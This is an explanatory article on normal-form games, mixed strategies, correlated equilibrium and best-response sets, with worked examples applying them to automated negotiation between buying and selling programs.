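# Normal-form games and best-response sets, and their use in automated negotiation

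## Players, actions and payoffs, and the parts of a negotiation

A normal-form game is a mathematical model of a situation in which several players each choose one option without seeing the others' choices, and the result for each player depends on all the choices together. It is the basic model of game theory, the mathematical study of interdependent decisions. A player's best-response set, for given choices by the others, contains every option that does at least as well for that player as any other. Computer scientists use both concepts to study automated negotiation, in which programs bargain on behalf of people or companies, for instance over the price and delivery date of a machine. The designer of such a program has to work out what will do well against the opposing program, which is a question about best responses. *Introduction to Automated Negotiation* (de Jonge, 2025), an open-access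 textbook for computer scientists, therefore includes a chapter on game theory, between one on modelling the opponent and one on evaluating negotiation algorithms.

Game theory began with parlour games. The French mathematician Émile Borel studied an extended form of Paper-Scissors-Rock. Von Neumann (1928) later proved the subject's first general theorem in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games"), for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern applied the theory to economics in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They listed bilateral monopoly, in which a single seller and a single buyer have to settle on terms, among the situations that economists had not yet described exactly. In 1950 John Nash published "The Bargaining Problem", on bargaining between two parties, and, separately, the notion of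 equilibrium that now bears his name.

### The normal-form game

A normal-form game has the following parts:

- a finite set of players, numbered 1 to n;
- for each player i, a finite set A_i of actions, from which the player chooses exactly one;
- for each player i, a utility function u_i, which assigns a number to every combination of actions.

An action profile, written a = (a_1, …, a_n), contains one action for each player. Player i's utility, u_i, depends on the whole profile, not just on player i's own action. Game theorists write a_−i for the actions of all players except i, so u_i(a_i, a_−i) is player i's utility when it chooses a_i and the others choose a_−i. A player is a role, such as "buyer", and an agent is the person or program that fills the role.

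A table called the payoff matrix can describe an entire two-player game. One player chooses a row, the other chooses a column, and the cell where they meet lists both players' utilities, the row player's first. The description grows quickly as players are added. Ten players with two actions each have 2^10 = 1,024 action profiles, and a full description needs ten numbers for each.

Three small games will do for most purposes. In Paper-Scissors-Rock a win pays 2, a draw 1 and a loss 0.

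| | Paper | Scissors | Rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paper** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **Scissors** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Rock** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police question two suspects in separate rooms. Each can cooperate with the other by keeping silent, or defect by giving evidence. If both keep silent, they get short sentences, but if only one gives evidence, that suspect goes free and the other gets the longest sentence.

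| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **Defect** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the Battle of the Sexes, a couple wants to spend the evening together, but the row player prefers a concert and the column player prefers a football match. Each gets a payoff of zero if they spend the evening apart.

| | Concert | Match |
|---|---|---|
| **Concert** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Match** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

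Textbooks usually say that the players in such games move simultaneously, meaning that each chooses without knowing the others' choices. Two firms that submit sealed bids, one on Monday and the other on Thursday, move simultaneously in this sense if nobody opens the first bid before the second arrives. If Thursday's bidder could read Monday's bid, the firms would be playing a different game. In Paper-Scissors-Rock, for example, a player who sees the other's hand first can win every time. Instead of choosing among three actions, that player chooses among plans that each specify a reply to Paper, a reply to Scissors and a reply to Rock, and there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 such plans. Game theorists can still write a game with visible moves in normal form by treating whole plans as the actions. A negotiation is a series of visible moves, so it can be written as a payoff matrix in this way.

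### What a utility number means

The numbers in a payoff matrix are utilities, not amounts of money or years of freedom. Von Neumann and Morgenstern defined utilities using gambles. If the worst outcome is set at 0 and the best at 10, the utility of any outcome in between is 10p, where p is the probability at which the player is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The 8 for mutual silence in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore means that a suspect is indifferent between mutual silence for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of going free and a 20% chance of the longest sentence.

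This works only for a player with orderly preferences. The player must be able to rank any two gambles, must not rank them in a circle, and must not reverse a ranking when the same third possibility enters both gambles with the same probability. A further technical condition guarantees that the probability p exists. In *Game Theory* (2013), Maschler, Solan and Zamir prove that any preferences with these properties have a utility function of this kind, and that the function is unique up to a positive affine transformation. This means that multiplying all of a player's utilities by a positive number α and adding any constant β gives numbers that represent the same preferences.

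If v = αu + β with α > 0, the expected value of v in any gamble is α times the expected value of u, plus β, so the gamble with the higher expected value under u also has the higher one under v. Other transformations can change a player's preferences between gambles, even when they preserve the order of the certain outcomes. For example, suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 5 and 10. The player prefers the middle outcome for certain to a gamble with a 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the worst, which has an expected utility of 4. Squaring the utilities gives 0, 25 and 100, which keeps the same order, but the gamble is now worth 40 and the middle outcome 25, so the player prefers the gamble.

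None of this specifies where the utility numbers for a particular buyer or supplier should come from. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called their own standpoint on this "mainly opportunistic" and assumed that everyone in the economy wants money and that money can stand in for satisfaction. Somebody has to write the utility function for a negotiating program, and the program will then act on those numbers whether or not they capture what its owner wants.

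### Why winning is not the aim

A two-player game is zero-sum if the two utilities add up to zero in every cell. In the Paper-Scissors-Rock table they add up to 2, but subtracting 1 from every number turns win, draw and loss into 1, 0 and −1, and by the invariance just described this is the same game. For most purposes, a constant-sum game can therefore be treated as zero-sum. The cells of the Prisoner's Dilemma add up to 16, 10 and 4, and those of the Battle of the Sexes to 3 and 0, so shifting the utilities by a constant cannot make the sums equal within either game. Games in which the sum can vary from cell to cell are called general-sum.

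In a zero-sum game, maximizing one's own payoff is the same as minimizing the opponent's. In a general-sum game, these are different aims. Suppose the column player in the Battle of the Sexes learns that the row player has already bought a concert ticket. Going to the concert gives the column player 1 and the row player 2, while going to the match gives both players 0. A column player determined not to finish behind would choose the match and give up a payoff of 1. Similarly, 8, 8 and 2, 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma are both draws, but both players would prefer 8, 8.

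Players' payoffs can be compared with each other only if something outside the theory ties their utility scales together. Each player's scale is arbitrary, so one can triple the column player's utilities in the Battle of the Sexes without changing anyone's preferences. The outcome 2, 1 then becomes 2, 3, and the column player appears to have gone from getting less than the row player to getting more. If players enjoy coming out ahead, their utility functions should already include that enjoyment, and the table for their game would contain different numbers.

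### Offers, deadlines and negotiating programs

Negotiation is general-sum almost by definition, since two parties have no reason to negotiate unless both could gain from a deal. Suppose a bakery wants to buy an oven, and its program negotiates with the manufacturer's program over two issues, price and delivery time. The price can be €8,000, €9,000 or €10,000, and delivery can take one week or four. An offer includes a value for every issue, so there are six possible offers. The buyer assigns 6, 3 and 0 points to the three prices, from lowest to highest, and adds 4 for one-week delivery. The seller assigns 0, 4 and 8 points to the same prices and adds 2 for four-week delivery.

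| Offer | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility |
|---|---|---|
| €8,000, one week | 10 | 0 |
| €8,000, four weeks | 6 | 2 |
| €9,000, one week | 7 | 4 |
| €9,000, four weeks | 3 | 6 |
| €10,000, one week | 4 | 8 |
| €10,000, four weeks | 0 | 10 |

Each agent also has a reservation value, which is the utility it gets if the talks end without agreement. Suppose this is 3 for both, because the bakery could make do with a second-hand oven and the manufacturer could sell to another customer. An offer is individually rational if it gives each agent at least its reservation value. Both €9,000 offers qualify, as does €10,000 with quick delivery.

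An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome makes one agent better off without making another worse off. An offer of €9,000 with slow delivery is not Pareto-optimal, because it yields 3 and 6, while €10,000 with quick delivery yields 4 and 8. Both sides would gain by switching, since this buyer gains more from quick delivery than this seller loses by providing it. That leaves two offers that are individually rational and Pareto-optimal, one worth 7 and 4, the other worth 4 and 8. Both agents prefer either offer to no deal, but they disagree about which to choose, like the couple with the concert and the match.

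Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (1996), treat the total utility of an offer as a secondary criterion, because a self-interested agent would not in general accept less for itself to raise the sum. Another reason for caution is that the utility scales are arbitrary. In the table, €10,000 with quick delivery has the highest total, 12. Doubling the buyer's utilities, including its reservation value, moves the highest total to €8,000 with quick delivery. That offer gives the buyer 20 and the seller 0, so the seller would refuse it. Rescaling does not change which offers are Pareto-optimal or individually rational.

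The problem is hard in practice because neither program has the whole table. Utility functions in automated negotiation are normally private, so the buyer's program has only the buyer's column and must estimate the seller's from the seller's offers. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give the example of two cars approaching an intersection. Each driver can tell from the other's lane where the other wants to go, but not how much getting there is worth to them. With private utilities, the two programs might well settle on €9,000 and slow delivery without detecting that another available deal would be better for both. By contrast, players in a textbook normal-form game are usually assumed to know every number in the matrix.

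The protocol sets the rules of the exchange, and the most common one for two agents is the alternating offers protocol. One agent makes an offer, and the other either accepts it, which ends the negotiation in agreement, or makes a counteroffer. This continues until someone accepts or a deadline arrives, set as a number of rounds or a span of clock time. If the deadline arrives first, both sides get their reservation values. For example, the buyer's program might open with €8,000 and one week, the seller's might counter with €10,000 and four weeks, and the buyer's might then move to €9,000 and one week. If this is the last turn, the seller's program should accept, because the offer gives it a utility of 4 and its reservation value is 3. If time remains, it could hold out for €10,000 with quick delivery, which has a utility of 8, but the buyer's program might never agree, so the better choice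 depends on how that program behaves.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare the protocol to the rules for moving the pieces in chess, and a strategy to how a player chooses the next move. Game theory has always assumed that a player adopts a strategy before the game starts and that it determines everything the player does afterwards. They concede that this assumption does not describe people very well. It fits computers well, because they are programmed in advance and so "make concrete the notion of 'strategy'". Zlotkin and Rosenschein were interested in designing good protocols, and they leave to others the question of how to program an agent once the protocol is fixed.

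Researchers test negotiating programs at the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), a tournament in which programs from different teams meet one another. According to ANAC (2026), it has run every year since 2010, partly to build a shared collection of scenarios, protocols and strategies against which people can measure new ideas. The 2026 edition ended in Bremen in August and had one league for programs that negotiate with other programs, one for programs that trade on behalf of factories in a simulated supply chain, and one for programs that bargain with people. According to ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL)* (2026), the organisers of the first league rewarded a program both for the agreement it reached and for how well it misled its opponent, which makes sense as a challenge only because utilities are private. Within each negotiation, the programs see and respond to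 each other's offers. But the teams must submit their programs by a fixed date, generally without having read their rivals' code, so their choice of program is a simultaneous move.

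## Mixed strategies and strategy profiles

A player who always plays Rock loses to anyone who notices the habit, and a team that always enters the same negotiating program runs a similar risk. Game theorists therefore allow players to choose at random, and they describe this using four terms that are easy to confuse.

An action is a single option in a normal-form game, such as Rock in Paper-Scissors-Rock. A pure strategy is a complete plan that involves no chance. In a game with one simultaneous move, a plan only has to name an action, so a pure strategy is the same as an action. The two differ when a player can react to something. A player who sees the other's hand first still has three actions but has 27 pure strategies, because each strategy specifies a response to all three possible hands. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, such as playing Paper with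 a probability of 40% and Scissors with 60%. A strategy profile contains one strategy for each player, and each player chooses only their own.

### Mixed strategies as points in a simplex

Let m_i(a_i) be the probability that player i's mixed strategy m_i assigns to action a_i. These probabilities cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The set of all player i's mixed strategies is a simplex, written Δ(A_i).

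With two actions, the simplex is a line segment. In the Battle of the Sexes, one end stands for always going to the concert, the other for always going to the match, and the midpoint for tossing a fair coin. With three actions, it is a triangle. The corners are the pure strategies, the points along an edge mix two actions, and the points inside mix all three, with equal thirds at the centre. The mix of 40% Paper and 60% Scissors lies three-fifths of the way along the edge from Paper to Scissors. Four actions give a tetrahedron, and k actions give a simplex of k − 1 dimensions, because the last probability follows from the others.

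### The expected utility of a profile

When players mix, a profile m = (m_1, …, m_n) no longer leads to one cell of the payoff matrix but to several, each with some probability. Player i's expected utility is the average of its utilities in those cells, weighted by their probabilities:

u_i(m) = Σ_a m_1(a_1) × … × m_n(a_n) × u_i(a)

The sum runs over all action profiles a. Suppose that in Paper-Scissors-Rock the row player plays Paper with probability 40% and Scissors with probability 60%, while the column player plays Scissors with probability 20% and Rock with probability 80%. Four action profiles can then occur.

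| Row, column | Probability | Row's utility | Column's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, Scissors | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0 | 2 |
| Paper, Rock | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 2 | 0 |
| Scissors, Scissors | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 1 | 1 |
| Scissors, Rock | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0 | 2 |

The row player's expected utility is 0.32 × 2 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.76. The column player's is 0.08 × 2 + 0.12 × 1 + 0.48 × 2 = 1.24. The two add up to 2, as the utilities do in every cell.

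The row player's expected payoff can also be computed by finding each action's expected payoff against the column player's mix, then averaging these using the row player's probabilities. The expected payoff is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for Paper and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for Scissors, so the average is again 0.4 × 1.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.76. Because a mix's expected payoff is an average over its actions, it is never higher than that of the best action in the mix.

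Averaging utilities makes sense only because they represent preferences over gambles, not just a ranking of outcomes. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 14*, describe two players who rank three outcomes in exactly opposite orders. Both might still prefer the middle outcome for certain to an even gamble between the other two, in which case their interests are not wholly opposed. A game is zero-sum only if the players have opposite preferences over gambles as well as outcomes.

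### Independent draws and a shared coin

The formula multiplies the players' probabilities, which is correct only if the players draw their actions independently. This means that knowing the row player's action does not change the probabilities of the column player's actions.

In the Battle of the Sexes, this independence assumption greatly reduces the equal payoffs the couple can achieve. If they agree to toss one coin and go to the concert on heads and the match on tails, they always spend the evening together, and each gets an average of (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. If they mix independently, with the row player going to the concert with probability p and the column player with probability q, the row player expects 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) and the column player expects pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q). These payoffs are equal only if p + q = 1, and each player then gets 3pq. This is at most 0.75, when p = q = 1/2,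 and the couple then spend half their evenings apart.

A probability distribution over the four cells of this game is a point in a tetrahedron. Players who mix independently can produce only the distributions on a curved surface inside it, where the probabilities of the two "together" cells have the same product as those of the two "apart" cells. The shared coin's distribution is not on this surface, because the first product is ½ × ½ and the second is zero.

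Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, trace the study of such schemes to a 1974 paper of the same title by the mathematician Robert Aumann, although Rosenthal was the first to use the term "correlated equilibrium", in the same year. The definition is easiest to state with a mediator. The mediator draws an action profile from a distribution p that everyone knows, and privately recommends to each player its own part of the profile. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. In symbols, for every player i, every action a_i that the mediator might recommend and every alternative b_i,

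Σ p(a_i, a_−i) u_i(a_i, a_−i) ≥ Σ p(a_i, a_−i) u_i(b_i, a_−i)

where both sums run over the others' actions a_−i. The shared coin passes this test. A row player who hears "concert" knows that the column player has heard the same, and would drop from 2 to 0 by going to the match. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, no mediator can get a suspect to keep silent, because defecting pays 2 more whatever the other suspect does.

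Private recommendations can achieve more than a coin flip that both players see. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The mediator picks one of the three cells other than the crash, each with probability 1/3. A driver who hears "straight" knows that the other will swerve, and gets 7 by obeying but 6 by swerving. A driver who hears "swerve" knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so obeying gives an average of (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and going straight gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both drivers therefore obey, and each averages 5. A public coin that only picks among the game's Nash equilibria, the profiles in which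 no player can gain by changing strategy alone, can give the two drivers equal payoffs of at most 4⅔. The mediator does better because a driver told to swerve does not know what the other will do.

Correlated equilibria are also easier to compute than Nash equilibria, because their defining conditions are linear inequalities in p. Forges and Ray report that in laboratory experiments the vast majority of subjects follow a mediator's recommendations, though their reasons are hard to establish.

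### Why mix in the right proportions?

Suppose the column player in the Battle of the Sexes goes to the concert with probability one third. The row player then expects a payoff of ⅔ from the concert, the match, or any mix of the two. But the column player is willing to mix only if the row player goes to the concert with probability two thirds. The equilibrium therefore requires the row player to use that probability, even though any other would give the row player the same expected payoff.

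A player mixes optimally only over actions that give the same expected payoff, so in every equilibrium with mixing, some player can deviate without penalty. Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, started from the objection that this makes such equilibria seem unstable. Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth (1992), in *Fictitious Play and the Interpretation of Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, point out that the objection applies whenever a player has several best replies, whether or not anyone mixes. How one answers this objection depends on what one takes the probabilities to describe.

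If mixed strategies describe deliberate randomizing, the classical reason to randomize is concealment. A Paper-Scissors-Rock player who mixes in equal thirds averages 1 even if the opponent discovers the mix. A player who mixes Paper and Scissors 40–60 averages only 0.6 if the opponent discovers the mix and replies with Scissors. Any chance of discovery therefore means the player is no longer indifferent between the two mixes. This argument is persuasive for zero-sum games, but in the Battle of the Sexes the row player has nothing to hide and would be glad for the column player to learn of a firm decision to go to the concert. Osborne and Rubinstein add that people who randomize on purpose usually do so to influence others. For example, a tax authority that audits at random wants taxpayers to know how often it audits, and it is not indifferent between a high rate and a low one.

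The probabilities can also describe a population. Suppose that each time the game is played, chance picks one player from a large group of row players and one from a large group of column players. Two thirds of the row group always go to the concert and one third always go to the match. Since no individual mixes, we need to explain why the shares stay where they are rather than why a player would mix correctly, and sometimes the shares would not stay there. Osborne and Rubinstein discuss a variant of Paper-Scissors-Rock in which draws are worth slightly more than usual. If a win is worth 2, a draw 1.3 and a loss 0, the only equilibrium is still to mix in equal thirds, and a population that does so averages (2 + 1.3 + 0)/3 = 1.1. A few newcomers who always show Paper also average 1.1 against the natives, but they get 1.3 when they meet each other. If success leads to more offspring or imitators,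 the newcomers will spread.

On Aumann's reading, each player picks a definite action, and only the other players are uncertain about it. The "two thirds" is the probability that the column player assigns to the row player's going to the concert. Aumann supports this reading with a theorem, which assumes that all players start from the same probabilities for every state of the world, including everyone's choices, and differ only in the information they have received. If every player maximizes expected utility given its information in every state, the distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium. The proof is short because the state of the world determines the players' actions, as the mediator's recommendations would. A player who has chosen the best action given its information cannot gain by switching, as the inequality for correlated equilibrium requires.

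The theorem does not show that the players will reach a Nash equilibrium, and it depends on common starting probabilities, which two teams that have never met may well lack. Osborne and Rubinstein also object that this reading makes an equilibrium a weak prediction, because it implies only that each player will choose an action that is optimal given the equilibrium beliefs, and in a mixed equilibrium several actions are optimal. Hendon and colleagues similarly treat a mixed equilibrium as an outside observer's expectation about the players. In their model, each player prepares for a single game by fictitious play, imagining a series of rounds and responding in each to how often actions have been played so far.

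Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues that the confusion comes from the word "strategy". Theorists usually explain a strategy as a plan of action but do not use the term consistently in that sense. Rubinstein prefers to treat an equilibrium strategy as a plan together with the considerations that make it optimal. On this view, the row player's "two thirds" is part of the column player's reasons for being willing to go to either event, and need not be an instruction that the row player follows.

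Harsanyi's own solution, called purification, gives each player a small private reason to prefer one action. Suppose the row player gets a bonus of εx for going to the concert, where ε is a small positive number and x, a number between 0 and 1, measures a mood that only the row player knows. The column player gets a similar bonus of εy for going to the match. Each considers every value of the other's number equally likely. Suppose also that each player goes to its favourite event if its number is above a threshold t, and to the other event otherwise. The column player then goes to the concert with probability t, so the row player expects 2t + εx from the concert and 1 − t from the match. These must be equal at the threshold, where x = t, which gives t = 1/(3 + ε).

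For ε = 0.1, each player goes to its favourite event with a probability of about 0.677. For ε = 0.01, the probability is about 0.668, and as ε shrinks to zero it approaches two thirds, the probability in the mixed equilibrium. Yet neither player randomizes, and each strictly prefers what it does except at the threshold. Harsanyi showed that a mixed equilibrium can "almost always" be obtained this way, as the limit of pure equilibria in games with small random disturbances to the payoffs. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* combines this approach with concealment in a model where each player's private information is how likely it thinks the opponent is to find out its mix.

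Purification requires that such private facts exist and vary in the right way. Osborne and Rubinstein are sceptical of a looser version, in which players act on private signals that have no bearing on their payoffs. They object that people usually give reasons for their choices, and that a manager whose decisions depended on breakfast would behave differently if the price of eggs changed. They add that anyone who applies this version to a case such as price competition should specify which outside factors determine the firms' prices, and that economists rarely do. The first objection does not apply to Harsanyi's bonuses, because they affect payoffs, but an analyst still has to find them in the real case.

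### Randomness in a negotiating program

Suppose the bakery wants its buying program to hold out for a low price with probability 30% and concede early with probability 70%. The programmer can write one program that draws a random number to choose between the two plans. Alternatively, the bakery can keep two deterministic programs, one for each plan, and choose which to send at random, with the same probabilities. In a single negotiation, the manufacturer's program faces the same distribution of behaviour either way, so the two methods are the same mixed strategy.

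Choosing a program at random once and choosing a move at random every round can give different results when the same parties meet repeatedly. In 100 rounds of Paper-Scissors-Rock against an opponent who remembers earlier rounds, a sender who draws lots once and then uses an "always Rock" program reveals its strategy in the first round and can lose the other 99. A program that draws a new number every round continues to get an average payoff of 1. Where the rules allow each team only one entry, a team that wants to mix has to put the random draw inside the program.

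A program will keep to 30% and 70% whether or not it gains by doing so, so indifference is not a problem for the program, but its designer still needs a reason to choose 30% rather than 50%. The other interpretations of a mixed strategy also apply to automated negotiation. If 30% of the bakeries in a market buy a stubborn program and the rest buy a flexible one, the manufacturer faces a 30–70 mix even though no program randomizes. The manufacturer can face the same mix if every bakery uses the same deterministic program, which holds out only when the bakery has a good second-hand oven in reserve. The manufacturer cannot see the reserve oven, only how often buyers hold out.

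Independence can also fail in software. Most programs compute their "random" numbers from a starting value, the seed, and two copies of a program with the same seed generate the same numbers. In Paper-Scissors-Rock, two such copies would tie every round, and the product formula would give the wrong probability for every cell. Two programmers can also share a seed on purpose, which gives their programs the equivalent of the couple's coin.

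## Best responses and best-response sets

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected utility when the other players' strategies are held fixed. The definition does not depend on where the player's assumptions about those strategies come from. A buyer's program may have estimated the seller's behaviour from past negotiations, or its designer may have guessed it.

In symbols, player i's mixed strategy m_i is a best response to m_−i if

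u_i(m_i, m_−i) ≥ u_i(m_i′, m_−i) for every m_i′ in Δ(A_i).

The best-response set BR_i(m_−i) contains every mixed strategy that meets this condition. Several strategies can tie for the highest payoff, so the set can have more than one member. An action is a mixed strategy that puts all its probability on one option, so the set can contain actions as well as mixtures of several actions. The rule that assigns a best-response set to each m_−i is player i's best-response correspondence. A correspondence is like a function, except that its values are sets.

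The row player's best responses to a column of a payoff matrix are the rows that give the row player the highest payoff in that column. In the first column of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the other suspect keeps silent, the row player gets 8 by keeping silent and 10 by defecting. In the second column, where the other suspect defects, the payoffs are 0 and 2. Defecting gives 2 more in each column, and therefore 2 more on average against any mixture of the two, so it is the only best response in every case. The column player compares payoffs along each row and gets the same result. Both suspects prefer 8, 8 to 2, 2, but this doesn't affect their best responses, because neither can move the outcome from one cell to the other alone.

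### Regret and approximate best responses

Suppose again that the column player in Paper-Scissors-Rock plays Scissors with probability 20% and Rock with probability 80%. Paper then earns the row player 1.6, Rock 1.2 and Scissors 0.2, so Paper is the only best response. The mixture of 40% Paper and 60% Scissors earns 0.76. The difference, 1.6 − 0.76 = 0.84, is the row player's regret, which is how much more it would have got from a best response:

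regret = max u_i(a_i, m_−i) − u_i(m_i, m_−i)

where the maximum runs over player i's actions. There is no need to search the mixtures as well, since none earns more than its best action. Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the player is using a best response. Battigalli (2025), in *Justifiability and Dominance*, calls the gain from switching to one particular alternative the "incentive to deviate". Regret is the largest of these incentives.

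The column player also has some regret. Its best response to the row player's mixture is Scissors, which would earn 1.4, but it gets only 1.24. It has regret even though it earns much more than the row player, because regret compares a player's payoff with what that same player could have earned.

An ε-best response is a strategy whose regret is at most ε. It is useful when finding an exact best response would take too long or when none exists. Suppose the bakery's program accepts a price if and only if it is below €10,000. If prices can be any real number, the manufacturer has no exact best response, because for every price the bakery would accept, there is a slightly higher one it would also accept. But the manufacturer can ask for a price as close to €10,000 as it likes, so it has an ε-best response for every positive ε. If prices must be in whole cents, €9,999.99 is an exact best response.

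ε is hard to interpret without the utility scale, because doubling a player's utilities doubles its regret. A mixture can also have a small regret even if it includes a poor action. Against the same column player, a mixture of 99% Paper and 1% Scissors has a regret of 0.014, although Scissors on its own has a regret of 1.4.

### Which mixtures are best responses

A mixed strategy is a best response exactly when every action it assigns positive probability is a best response. This is often called the indifference lemma, because these actions must all have the same expected payoff.

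The regret of a mixture is the average of its actions' regrets, weighted by their probabilities. In the example above, Paper has a regret of 0 and Scissors has a regret of 1.4, so the mixture's regret is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84. Since no action has negative regret, a mixture has zero regret if and only if every action it plays with positive probability has zero regret.

Battigalli proves one direction by showing how to improve a mixture that uses an action that is not a best response. Moving all of that action's probability to a better action raises the player's expected payoff by the probability moved times the difference between the two actions' payoffs. Moving the 60% from Scissors to Paper raises the row player's payoff by 0.6 × (1.6 − 0.2) = 0.84, which removes all of the player's regret.

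It follows that one can describe the whole best-response set by listing the best actions. The set consists of all mixtures of them and nothing else, which makes it a face of the simplex. A face of a triangle is a corner, an edge or the triangle itself, and all three occur in Paper-Scissors-Rock:

- Against 20% Scissors and 80% Rock, the best-response set is the Paper corner.
- Against one half Paper, one sixth Scissors and one third Rock, Paper and Scissors each earn 7/6 and Rock earns 2/3, so the set is the edge from Paper to Scissors.
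- Against equal thirds, every action earns 1, so the set is the whole triangle.

In a finite game, a player always has at least one pure best response to the others' strategies, because one of finitely many expected payoffs must be the highest. A player who knows those strategies therefore never needs to randomize. Players can have reason to randomize to conceal their moves, but the definition of a best response excludes this reason by holding the opponents' strategies fixed. In automated negotiation, a deterministic program can therefore do as well as any randomizing one against a given opponent, even an opponent that randomizes. Finding that program can still be hard, because a game with many moves has an enormous number of pure strategies.

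### The jump in the correspondence

In the Battle of the Sexes, let p be the probability that the row player goes to the concert and q the probability that the column player does. The row player's expected payoff is 2q from the concert and 1 − q from the match, which are equal at q = 1/3. The column player's expected payoff is p from the concert and 2(1 − p) from the match, which are equal at p = 2/3. The row player's best response is therefore the concert if q > 1/3, the match if q < 1/3, and any mix of the two if q = 1/3. The column player's best response is the concert if p > 2/3, the match if p < 2/3, and any mix if p = 2/3.

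| Column's probability q | Row's best responses | Row's probability p | Column's best responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | match (p = 0) | below 2/3 | match (q = 0) |
| exactly 1/3 | every p from 0 to 1 | exactly 2/3 | every q from 0 to 1 |
| above 1/3 | concert (p = 1) | above 2/3 | concert (q = 1) |

The thresholds differ because the row player values the concert more, and so will go there with a lower chance of company. On a graph with q on the horizontal axis and p on the vertical, the row player's correspondence runs along the bottom to q = 1/3, rises vertically to the top, and continues along it. The column player's correspondence has a similar step shape, and the two cross at the game's Nash equilibria.

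The row player's best response changes abruptly at q = 1/3, but its payoff does not. A best response earns the larger of 2q and 1 − q, which falls steadily to 2/3 at the threshold and then rises. A row player who believes that q is 0.33 will go to the match. If q is really 0.34, the match earns 0.66 and the concert would have earned 0.68, so the player loses 0.02. The loss is much larger if the player believes that q is 0.3 when it is really 0.6, because the match then earns 0.4 instead of 1.2. An estimate of an opponent's strategy therefore does not have to be exact, even near a threshold, where a small error can change the player's choice.

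Although the best-response correspondence jumps, it has a closed graph. This means that if a sequence of opponents' strategies m_−i^k converges, and a sequence of best responses m_i^k to them also converges, then the limit of the best responses is a best response to the limit of the opponents' strategies. This holds because expected utility is a sum of products of probabilities and fixed payoffs, and is therefore continuous. For any alternative m_i′, m_i^k does at least as well as m_i′ against m_−i^k for every k, so the inequality also holds in the limit. Since m_i′ can be any alternative, the limit strategy is a best response.

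The same property holds in many games with infinitely many strategies. In *Strategy subsets closed under rational behavior*, Basu and Weibull (1991) use a theorem of Berge to derive it for games with continuous payoffs and closed, bounded strategy sets. A best response also always exists in such games. The manufacturer had no best price because its payoff was discontinuous, dropping suddenly at €10,000.

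No single-valued function could replace the correspondence without losing the closed graph. Any function that picks one best response for each q must pick the match below 1/3 and the concert above it. A closed graph would then have to include both actions at 1/3, but a function can take only one value there. A tie-breaking rule such as "go to the concert if indifferent" discards the other action and all the mixtures of the two. In Paper-Scissors-Rock, a rule that always picked a single action would leave no equilibrium, since the only equilibrium is for both players to play each action with probability 1/3. Proofs that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium rely on the closed graph and on the fact that a mixture of two best responses is also a best response.

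One can smooth out the jump by having the player choose better actions more often, but not always the best one. A common formula gives each action a probability proportional to e^(x/γ), where x is the action's expected payoff and γ > 0 controls how often the player makes mistakes. With γ = 0.1 and q = 0.4, the concert has an expected payoff of 0.8 and the match 0.6, so the row player chooses the concert with a probability of about 88%. This rule is continuous, but it gives only approximate best responses. Here the regret is about 0.12 × 0.2 = 0.024.

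### Actions that are never a best response

Some actions are not a best response to anything the opponent might do. Suppose the row player has three actions, with these payoffs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | 0 |
| **Middle** | 1 | 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 3 |

If the column player chooses Left with probability q, Top earns 3q on average and Bottom earns 3(1 − q). One of these is always at least 1.5, while Middle earns 1, so Middle is never a best response. Neither Top nor Bottom beats Middle in both columns, since Top earns less than Middle against Right and Bottom earns less against Left. But playing Top and Bottom with equal probability earns 1.5 on average in both columns.

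An action is strictly dominated if some other strategy, pure or mixed, gives a higher payoff against every combination of the other players' actions. The definition must include mixed strategies because some actions, such as Middle, are strictly dominated by a mixture but not by any single row.

The comparison is easier to see in a diagram where each row is a point, with its payoff against Left on the horizontal axis and its payoff against Right on the vertical. The row player's mixtures fill the triangle with corners (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3). For a given q, points with the same expected payoff form a straight line, and lines farther up and to the right have higher payoffs. The best responses are the points of the triangle on the highest-payoff line that touches it. The only best response is (3, 0) or (0, 3), except when q is one half, when every point on the edge between them is a best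 response. The point (1, 1) is never a best response because it lies below and to the left of that edge.

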